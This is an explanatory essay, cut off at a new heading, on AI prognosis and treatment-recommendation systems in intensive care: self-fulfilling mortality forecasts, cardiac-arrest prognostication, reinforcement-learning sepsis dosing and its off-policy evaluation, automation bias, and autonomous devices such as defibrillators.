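Recent models rank intensive care patients by risk of death fairly well. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used data from the first 24 hours of 2,353 intensive care stays. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.855. Logistic regression, an older statistical method, reached 0.823, and the margins of error overlap. Only 8 per cent of the patients died, so false alarms were common. Averaged over the possible cut-offs, about a third of the patients the best model flagged as likely to die did die. The paper does not report calibration.

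Patients and relatives can now also ask a chatbot for a forecast. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could predict how long cancer patients would live. The models had no special training for the task and were given short case descriptions based on patients' records. The researchers compared them with random survival forests, a standard machine-learning method, trained separately for each of five cancers in two large groups of patients.

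GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the forest in accuracy on survival time. For prostate cancer in one group, its average error was 5.5 years and the forest's was 6.6. For lung cancer in the same group, the errors were 2.35 and 2.16 years. But it was worse than the forest at ranking patients by survival for every cancer in both groups. On the c-index, a version of the AUROC for survival times, it scored 0.75 for those prostate patients and the forest scored 0.82. It also tended to underestimate survival over longer periods, which is the more dangerous error when someone is deciding whether to stop treatment. The article is inconsistent on calibration. In the results, GPT-5.6 Sol fails a formal test for every cancer in both groups, but the discussion lists two exceptions. Average errors measured in years are also of little use for judging a forecast about a patient who may die this week.

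Neither study compared its models with doctors, which is the comparison Claire would need. Prince and colleagues argue that an AI forecast should at least be more accurate than clinicians' own, which they describe as often inaccurate near the end of life. A fair comparison is hard to run. *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty* assessed hospital staff's survival forecasts for severely frail older patients and marked each one as correct or incorrect. But if a doctor gives Marsh a one in four chance, what happens to her can't show whether the forecast was right. Researchers would need percentages from doctors and from the model for the same patients, and then have to count how many patients survived at each predicted percentage. They would also need treatment to continue regardless of the forecast, which often doesn't happen in intensive care.

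### How a forecast can make itself true

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as having a poor outlook, and 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment from 90, without regard to which of them would recover, and all 90 die. About 2 of the other 10 recover. The hospital's records show 2 per cent survival instead of 20. Eighteen people who would have recovered have died, and nobody can tell from the records who they were. A new model trained on those records would forecast 98 per cent mortality. If doctors treat next year's patients the same way, that forecast will look accurate.

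*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example to show how the error can grow. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. Its model predicts 9 per cent survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and die. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, the forecast falls to zero. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital can't find out because it never offers it to them.

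The usual tests don't detect this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves it for a deliberately simple hospital, where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before doctors have the model, they treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a cut-off. The model is harmful if it leaves either group worse off than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it.

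If treatment helps both patients with a better forecast and those with a worse one, but doctors give it only to the first group, the model's AUROC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone, the patients who lose treatment do worse, so the model is both harmful and self-fulfilling. We can see this by adding to the 100 flagged patients another 100 with a better outlook, whose treatment always continues.

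| | Survivors among 100 flagged patients | Survivors among 100 others | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |
| Doctors act on the forecast | 2 | 60 | 0.84 |

Eighteen more people die, which widens the gap between the groups and so improves the model's score. The mechanism is the same as in the theorem, although the theorem assumes that every flagged patient loses treatment and ten keep it here. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which a harmful model's AUROC rose by more than 0.1 without an extreme treatment effect.

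A rising AUROC can also reflect a benefit to patients. If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same rule would save patients who had the better forecast, and it would also widen the gap. A useful model may also appear to get worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a warning system for dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs that keep the pressure from dropping, the warning counts as a false alarm.

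Checking calibration does not solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it either changed no treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. Such a model may still help a family prepare for a death, but it hasn't improved any treatment decision. The retrained model in our example would pass both checks, because doctors were already withdrawing treatment when the hospital collected the training data, and they still are.

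*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically ill Adults with Acute Ischemic Stroke* sets two accuracy conditions for a "reliable" prediction model: an AUROC above 0.8 and no sign of poor calibration when researchers test it on other patients. The retrained model, which forecasts 2 per cent survival for one group and 60 per cent for the other, would meet both conditions in any hospital with the same withdrawal habits. The guideline also grades the risk of bias in the underlying studies, and a careful reader would have to use that grading to detect the influence of withdrawal on the forecasts.

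### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors have studied this problem most in patients like Marsh. About 80 per cent of people resuscitated from cardiac arrest remain in a coma at first, and nearly two-thirds eventually die of brain injury, according to *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*. Few of them meet the criteria for brain death. Most die after doctors forecast a poor recovery and withdraw treatment.

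Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, followed 2,391 cardiac arrest patients at one American centre. Brain death accounted for 246 deaths, and another 867 patients died after life support was withdrawn because of a poor neurological outlook. Half of those withdrawals came within 76 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients who woke and left hospital took longer than 91 hours to wake.

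To estimate how many of the dead might have recovered, Elmer and colleagues gave 38 international experts the full details of 1,431 cases, with about three experts reviewing each case. In 64 per cent of cases, at least one expert thought the patient had had a 1 per cent chance or better of waking and leaving hospital. One expert and a 1 per cent chance are low thresholds, and if the required chance is raised to 10 per cent, the share falls to 14 per cent. The abstract describes all 1,431 cases as deaths after withdrawal of life support, but 564 of them were deaths from organ failure or a second arrest. The experts also knew that every patient had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

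The experts' estimates fell on different sides of the 1 per cent line in nearly half the cases, yet their typical confidence was still "very certain". The estimates from Marsh's two doctors are both far above that line, but disagreements like theirs are common.

Current guidelines try to prevent hasty forecasts. The 2025 European rule, as Resuscitation Council UK sets it out, applies to patients who are still unconscious at least 72 hours after their heart restarted, once doctors have ruled out sedatives and other causes of a misleading result. A poor outcome is then likely if at least two of these signs are present:

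- no pupil or corneal reflexes at 72 hours or later
- no response in the brain's cortex, on either side, to an electrical pulse at the wrist
- a "highly malignant" EEG, meaning almost no brain activity, or bursts separated by silence
- a blood level above 60 micrograms per litre of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells
- continuous muscle jerking within the first 72 hours
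- widespread injury on a CT or MRI scan

The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) also rejects relying on any single finding, and it counts the 72 hours only from when the patient is at normal temperature and off sedatives. If doctors have cooled the patient, that usually means waiting at least five days after the arrest. On her ninth day, Marsh is probably past both limits, but her kidneys have failed, and the American Heart Association warns that failing organs and lingering drugs can distort the tests. If the tests conflict, it allows further observation as an option. The European rule also separates the forecast from the decision to withdraw treatment, which should take into account age, other illnesses and the patient's preferences.

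*Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* lists a false-positive rate of 0 per cent in most studies for each of the main signs of a poor outcome, meaning that no patient with the sign recovered. But if doctors stop treatment when they see the sign, no patient with it gets the chance to recover, and the rate will be zero even if the sign is unreliable. The American Heart Association acknowledges this bias and rates the overall certainty of the evidence as low. The signs also leave many patients unclassified. Absent reflexes, for example, identify only about a fifth of those who go on to do badly.

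AI software that reads EEGs or brain scans has to learn from the same outcomes. For example, *The semi-quantitative cardiac arrest brain ischemia (CABI) score for magnetic resonance imaging* tested a scoring method that radiologists apply by eye. Of the study's 90 patients, 63 had treatment withdrawn, nearly always because doctors expected poor neurological recovery. Scans typically took place on day five and withdrawals just before day six, so the scans may well have influenced some of those decisions. A neural network trained on these patients could appear to predict whose brain cannot recover when it has learned which scans lead doctors to withdraw treatment.

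A "poor outcome" may also not mean death. Elmer and colleagues counted leaving hospital conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, because many such patients improve later. Other studies count it as a poor outcome. A model's forecast depends on which definition its developers chose, and somebody should explain that definition to Claire before she compares the forecast with what her mother would accept.

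### What the remedies can fix

The most direct remedy is to study patients whose doctors did not stop treatment. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, and 28 of those had at most slight disability.

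Single early signs were sometimes misleading. In the first week, 5 of the 29 patients with good outcomes and reflex tests had no pupil or corneal reflexes. By the second week, this was true of 1 of 33. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome, which supports the European rule. But with at most 33 people, the true error rate could still be around one in ten. The German study also used a stricter cut-off for neuron-specific enolase, 90 instead of 60, so it does not directly test the 2025 rule.

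Goetze and colleagues left out 39 patients whose treatment stopped early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly, which makes it less likely that many would have recovered but does not rule it out. Doctors and families also saw the test results throughout, and could still withdraw treatment after four weeks. Elmer and colleagues caution that even in countries where withdrawal is illegal or rare, doctors who expect a patient to die may treat her less intensively.

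Prince and colleagues suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier decision affected, and they accept that this leaves less data to learn from. In the example of 100 flagged patients, counting each withdrawal as half a patient raises the survival estimate only from 2 per cent to 3.6 per cent. Ignoring the withdrawals gives the correct 20 per cent, but that estimate rests on ten patients, and 2 survivors in 10 is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The method also works only if the ten patients whose treatment continued resemble the other ninety. They may not, because doctors choose whom to keep treating and presumably choose patients who look more likely to recover.

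Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that forecast what would happen under a stated treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. One technique gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to get the treatment they received. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients are under 50, and that with continued treatment 10 of them would recover, as would 10 of the 80 older patients. Doctors continue treating 10 of the younger patients, of whom 5 recover, and 8 of the older patients, of whom 1 recovers. Leaving out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn gives 6 recoveries out of 18, or 33 per cent, which is too high. The technique counts each treated younger patient twice and each treated older patient ten times, which gives the correct figure of 20 recoveries in 100.

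The correction works here because the doctors' choices depended only on age, and the records include age. If the doctors had also kept treating patients who squeezed a nurse's hand, and nobody had written that down, the estimate would again be too high. And if they had withdrawn treatment from every older patient, there would be no older survivor to count ten times, and no calculation could show how many would have survived with continued treatment.

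Waiting before making a forecast prevents some errors because it gives sedatives time to wear off and late wakers time to wake. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the plan for a trial in cardiac arrest patients, goes further than the 72-hour rule. A doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis and gives no recommendation about withdrawal. The team may not withdraw treatment before the prognosis merely because it expects a poor outcome. But a wrong forecast of a poor outcome on day five can still lead the team to withdraw treatment on day six, which then causes the poor outcome. Waiting also adds to the burden on patients who will not recover.

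A prospective trial tests whether patients do better when doctors have the model. Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which chance decides which hospitals or teams get the model. If the teams without the model kept treating all 100 flagged patients, the trial would reveal the 18 extra deaths that the AUROC did not show. But if those teams were already withdrawing treatment from 90 of the 100, survival would be 2 per cent in both groups. The trial would then correctly find that the model did no additional harm, and doctors would go on believing that these patients cannot recover. Trials also take years, and treatment or the model may change in that time.

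The best evidence for judging the pessimistic forecasts that matter most comes from patients whose treatment continued, even if the group is small. A hospital still needs a trial before it relies on a model, because a correct forecast can lead to bad decisions.

### Missing readings, other hospitals and later years

Hospital records have large gaps. In the data that Zhu and colleagues prepared for explanations of the forecasts, lactate, a blood marker of failing circulation, was missing for 81.5 per cent of patients and temperature for 93.4 per cent. Doctors tend to measure lactate when they are worried, so a missing value may suggest that a patient seemed well. A model can learn this pattern, but its forecasts will then be misleading in a hospital where nurses measure lactate in everyone. Language models wrote the explanations, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the text may sound more certain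 than the data justify unless it mentions what is missing.

Local practices also affect the outcomes. *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores for in-hospital cardiac arrest* describes two that distort estimates of survival after resuscitation in hospital. Frail patients often have an order not to attempt resuscitation, so many are missing from the data, and the survival rate looks too high for patients in general. Teams also stop some attempts early because they judge them futile, which makes survival look too low. A hospital with different practices would need to test a prediction score on its own patients before trusting the percentages.

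A forecast needs to be tested more than once because treatments and patients change. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and updating, but concede that there is little guidance on how to do it safely. Their ECMO example shows that retraining on recent records can make a forecast worse if the earlier forecast influenced those records.

Software can compare a new patient's entries with the training data and warn when few earlier patients resemble her. This warning would help with a rare disease or an impossible blood pressure. The software can't detect a difference that nobody entered, such as how well Marsh coped with chemotherapy. It also wouldn't warn about the 100 flagged patients, because they look exactly like the patients in the training data, most of whom died after their doctors stopped treatment.

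## What happens when a system recommends or carries out a treatment?

Some systems go beyond forecasting and propose a treatment, such as a dose of noradrenaline for Marsh over the next four hours. They have a directive role only if hospital rules require staff to follow them or if they control the pump that delivers the drug.

The most debated systems are those for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels) to keep blood flowing to the organs. Doctors often disagree about how much of each a patient needs and when to start, so a system that could learn the best doses from past patients would be valuable.

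### How a program learns which dose to recommend

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program called the AI Clinician. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the series of actions that earns the greatest reward. Game-playing programs learn this way by trying moves and seeing which ones win. Trying doses on patients would be unethical, so the AI Clinician learned from the records of about 13,700 intensive care admissions at an American teaching hospital.

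The researchers cut each record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program grouped steps with similar readings into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. For each state and action, the researchers estimated from the records how likely a patient was to move to each of the other states. They assigned a reward only at the end, which was plus 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not.

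The program then works backwards from survival or death. Suppose that after a high dose of vasopressor, 60 per cent of past patients in Marsh's state moved to a better state and 40 per cent to a worse one, and that after a low dose the proportions were reversed. If 90 per cent of patients in the better state eventually survive, that state is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If half of those in the worse state survive, it is worth 0. The high dose is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48 and the low dose 32, so the program chooses the high dose. This choice changes the value of Marsh's state, and so of every state that can lead to it. The program recalculates until no choice changes. The result is a policy, a list with one recommended action for each of the 750 states.

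This method assumes that a patient's future depends only on her present state and the next dose. Two patients with the same blood pressure can share a state even if one is recovering and the other is collapsing.

The reward also contains a value judgment. It is 100 whether a survivor goes home well or needs round-the-clock care. In terms of the threshold formula, the developers have valued every survivor's recovery equally, including recoveries the patient would have considered worse than death. A dose that is best by this measure may therefore be wrong for Marsh, even if the program has estimated her chance of survival perfectly.

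### Testing a policy on patients whom doctors treated differently

The AI Clinician never treated a patient. Komorowski and colleagues estimated its results by off-policy evaluation, which uses the outcomes of patients treated under one policy, in this case the doctors', to estimate what would have happened under another. They used a form called weighted importance sampling. For each step of a patient's treatment, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. The product of these ratios is the patient's weight. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends count heavily, while the others count for little or nothing. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of all the patients' outcomes.

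On a second set of 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, the AI Clinician's estimated value was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Doctors had given vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and its policy would have given them 30 per cent of the time.

Off-policy evaluation can mislead when doctors act on information missing from the records. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that nobody recorded. Doctors give those 50 a vasopressor and give the rest no drug.

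| Patients | Survive under the doctors | Would survive with no drug |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with normal skin, given no drug | 45 | 45 |
| 50 with mottled skin, given the drug | 30 | 20 |
| All 100 | 75 | 65 |

To evaluate a policy of giving nobody the drug, the method can use only the 50 patients who went without it. Of these, 45 survived, so it estimates 90 per cent survival, compared with 75 per cent under the doctors' decisions. But ten more patients would die under the no-drug policy. More records of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would still omit the sign.

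Another difficulty is that few patients receive the doses a policy recommends at every step. The records averaged about 14 four-hour steps. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step, about one patient in 16,000 would match the policy throughout, or about five of the 79,073. Researchers can give partial matches a little weight, but a few patients may still dominate the estimate.

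Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. But a patient who keeps deteriorating may need unusual doses and then die of the illness, so this pattern doesn't show that the recommended dose would have saved her.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original article, a policy of giving nobody any fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They doubted that leaving septic patients untreated could be better than treating them, and suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

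Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the comparison was unfair. When weighted importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy, it discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. They argued that if the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that the AI Clinician did not simply learn to withhold treatment. But in explaining the bias, they also concede that the method can score a dangerous policy above the doctors' because of which patients it counts, and the AI Clinician's own score comes from the same method.

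Jeter and colleagues also argued that the evaluation largely leaves hard cases out of the AI Clinician's score. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in the AI Clinician's score if the system would have chosen very different doses. Komorowski and colleagues answered that when the doctors and the system disagree, little can be inferred about either, and that nothing suggested their policy favoured the least sick patients. They accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimate, including its confidence interval, might be biased.

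The critics then built their own version, using hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had all received fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected, fairly, that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single example proves little. They added that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests the case was unusual.

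The criticism of the four-hour steps is harder to dismiss. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can plunge, then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The record for that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so a program could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues called four hours "quite coarse" and defended it as a first compromise with the available data. They also defended rewarding only long-term survival, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes worsened survival.

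As a safeguard, Komorowski and colleagues had restricted the AI Clinician to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of past patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, nearly a third, at most 5 per cent had. Recommending such a rarely used action could reflect a real discovery, but the evidence for it comes from the fewest patients. The researchers wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

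### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with noradrenaline first and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The training reward combined survival in hospital with hourly changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and noradrenaline dose.

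The researchers tested the learned rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Doctors had started vasopressin in 31 per cent of these patients, and the rule would have started it in 87 per cent. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on less noradrenaline, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When treatment matched the rule in a given hour, the patient's adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower than when it did not (95 per cent confidence interval, 9 to 27 per cent).

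That study compared patients whose treatment happened to match the rule with patients whose treatment did not, and no doctor saw the rule's recommendations. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

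Patients whose treatment matched the rule may have differed in other ways. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the model had no information on antibiotics, bacterial cultures or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both matching the rule and death by a ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically compatible with no benefit. Prompt control of an infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

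The design of the reward matters too. Murray and colleagues report that a death subtracted 20 points and each reduction in noradrenaline added 1. If we ignore the small discount for later rewards, 20 hourly reductions would cancel out a death. They recommend a test in which such small rewards can never outweigh mortality. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every component equal weight, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they used two-hour steps. Coarser steps discard information, so the two-hour result doesn't refute the rule, but a doctor would want a recommendation that didn't depend on the length of the time step.

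Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled result of a 5 per cent lower risk of death, with a margin of error from 13 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. Better timing could produce a larger benefit, but Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that how sick the patient is when vasopressin starts matters more than the exact timing. Patients who receive it late may do worse because they were already sicker.

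A randomised trial called VASSPR compares earlier and later use of vasopressin in septic shock. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, participating hospitals follow one of two strategies, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, though doctors can depart from the strategy for an individual patient. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support earlier treatment, but a hospital could adopt the threshold without using reinforcement learning.

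Neither the AI Clinician nor the OVISS rule has shown a survival benefit in these studies, because doctors did not receive their recommendations while treating real patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

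### What doctors do with a recommendation

Off-policy evaluation assumes that doctors follow the policy, but they may reject or change its recommendations. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 intensive care clinicians a version of the AI Clinician and asked them to think aloud while treating four simulated patients. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians* (2023), some clinicians ignored the recommendations, some relied on at least part of every one, and some considered each as a whole before accepting or rejecting it. Most negotiated, accepting parts of some recommendations, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor. They worried that the system had no information about the patient's general appearance, and doubted it when it contradicted their training.

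Such a small study could not show whether negotiating leads to better decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. The advice came from a newer system, which finds the 100 past patients most similar to the present one and groups them by which of twelve treatments they received. It then recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The groups average only about eight patients, so one death more or fewer can change the recommendation.

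In an off-policy evaluation on the records of 6,928 patients, this system scored higher than the doctors on average. But its advantage fell significantly in the complex cases where doctors most want help: patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, and patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. In both groups, its estimated value was lower than the doctors', though the margins of error were wide.

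The experiment used six complex cases. Five experts rated every possible treatment in advance, without seeing the system's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had their highest rating. Each physician was randomly assigned one of three kinds of advice, and also treated one case without advice as a baseline.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
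|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who were shown one recommended treatment did far better than they would have by following it. They also did better than physicians who were shown options to avoid. They did better than unaided physicians too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment does not establish that any of the three kinds of advice helps.

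The physicians showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output against better evidence. Those who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Physicians who saw treatments to avoid also followed bad advice. When the system warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

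Many physicians treated a recommendation as a starting point, which limited the damage. When the advice was poor, they often changed the level of either fluid or vasopressor and kept the other as recommended. These adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans further from the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians re-examine the case. This explanation is tentative because only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder. One of them felt as if someone were "watching over" their judgement.

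In this experiment, physicians who saw several options were drawn to them whether they were good or bad, so offering several options may not protect doctors from bad advice. Some also found conflicting suggestions frustrating. But the physicians were responding to written cases with no patient present, and the experiment used expert ratings as a substitute for survival. Sivaraman and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice.

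### Advice under time pressure

A trauma team may have only a minute to question a recommendation, while doctors in intensive care may have an hour. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, showed 12 simulated cases of injured children to 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained providers from six American health systems. Participants heard a report of about 90 seconds on each child and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

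In three cases participants had no AI support. In another three, a screen summarised the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the screen also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision. The researchers controlled the advice and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

Participants' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both information and recommendations as without support (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.2 to 2.7). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other, so these results do not establish that the recommendations made the difference.

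Another reason for doubt is that some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may come from chance or from differences between the cases. Recommendations appeared only after the spoken report, when participants had already made about a third of their decisions. Of these early decisions, 64 per cent were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55 per cent in the cases with information alone, even though the screens had been the same up to that point.

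Participants who had already answered rarely changed their minds. After a correct recommendation appeared, they corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had already given. After a wrong one appeared, they abandoned 2 of 31 right answers. The wrong recommendations may also have discouraged them from reconsidering another 26 answers that were already wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' accuracy between correct and wrong recommendations, but participants saw a wrong one in only 71 decisions, too few to rule out serious automation bias.

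Showing the advice earlier might give it more influence, but it would then be based on less information about the patient. Mastrianni and colleagues cite experiments in which people asked to decide before seeing advice became less likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Waiting therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them less likely to accept good advice too.

Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations, while eighteen said they took them into account. Some worried about legal trouble if they overrode the system, and one surgical trainee expected to be afraid to contradict it. Disagreeing with a system can therefore feel risky to staff even when their hospital formally allows it.

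### A device that acts alone

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator delivers treatment without a doctor approving each one. Doctors place it under the skin, usually near the collarbone, and in most models a wire connects it to the heart. They may offer one to people at high risk of a lethal heart rhythm, including many who have survived a cardiac arrest. If the heart beats faster than a programmed rate for long enough, the device checks the pattern and delivers rapid pacing or an electric shock.

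In ventricular fibrillation, the rhythm for which a shock is most urgent, the heart pumps almost no blood and the person loses consciousness within seconds. She cannot decide then whether she wants a shock, and waiting for a doctor could kill her. Her chance to decide comes earlier, when doctors explain the implantable defibrillator and ask for her consent to implant it. The defibrillator carries out a choice she has already made, so she has used her authority to decide even though no person approves the shock.

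An implanted defibrillator responds only to a small set of heart rhythms, and within seconds it can detect whether a shock worked. It does not estimate whether the patient will recover from pneumonia or whether her life is worth prolonging. A fast but harmless rhythm or a damaged wire can mistakenly set off a painful shock in someone who is awake. But patients can weigh that risk in advance, and randomised trials have shown that defibrillators prolong life in selected groups.

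A patient who agreed to an implanted defibrillator can later choose to have its shocks turned off. Someone dying of cancer may no longer want the device to treat a heart rhythm that would otherwise let her die quickly, and repeated shocks can make her last hours distressing. A clinician can switch off the shocks without surgery and usually leave the pacemaker function on. In an emergency, a magnet placed over the device suspends the shocks in most models. If the patient has lost the capacity to decide, the same rules apply as for other decisions about her treatment. It helps if doctors discuss deactivation before implanting the device, because otherwise the first conversation may come after the shocks have begun.

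### Could a sepsis or ventilator system meet the same conditions?

Letting a system choose Marsh's doses by itself would raise a problem of consent, because she became ill without warning and never agreed to automatic dosing. Claire or the doctors could accept it under the local rules for patients without capacity, but they would need to know what the system was designed to achieve. Agreeing to a pump that keeps blood pressure above a chosen level is different from agreeing to one designed to maximise 90-day survival, whatever state the patient is left in.

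Sepsis doesn't provide a narrow trigger either. In the 2026 experiment, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case, and the experts gave as many as four treatments their highest rating. The AI Clinician's reward also arrives up to 90 days after a dose, so neither the program nor a nurse can quickly check whether the dose was right.

A simpler controller is more like the defibrillator. Komorowski and colleagues mention research on systems that give fluid or vasopressor when blood pressure falls. A doctor could choose the target and the maximum dose, and staff could see within minutes whether the pressure had recovered. They point out that such a system doesn't resolve the harder questions, including which target is best for the patient. Leaving those questions to the doctor is an advantage as far as authority is concerned.

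The same distinction applies to ventilators. Some already adjust breathing support quickly and automatically, within limits that clinicians set, using measurements such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. A poor sensor reading can still cause a harmful adjustment. Software that decided when Marsh should come off the ventilator for good would need to make a much broader judgement, because she might die without it and her wishes would matter as much as her oxygen level.

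When staff switch off a defibrillator, the patient's heart usually keeps beating until a dangerous rhythm occurs. Marsh, however, depends on noradrenaline every minute, so a nurse who turns off an automatic dosing system must take over the dose immediately. The hospital therefore needs one control that returns the pump to manual operation and a separate procedure for withdrawing the drug. If the team and Claire agree to let Marsh die, staff must disable the automatic control before they lower the dose, or the system will raise the dose again as her blood pressure falls.

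## Can a system judge a treatment decision without directing it?

A pump can hold Marsh's blood pressure at a target, but Claire and the consultant disagree about whether treatment should continue. Software that judges would assess that question and leave the choice to people. It could criticise a proposed plan, set out the case for and against each option, or adjudicate by declaring whose position is better supported. People keep the most freedom to decide when the software criticises, because they start with their own plan. An adjudicator's verdict is the hardest to set aside, because the side it favours can cite it.

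### Criticising a plan

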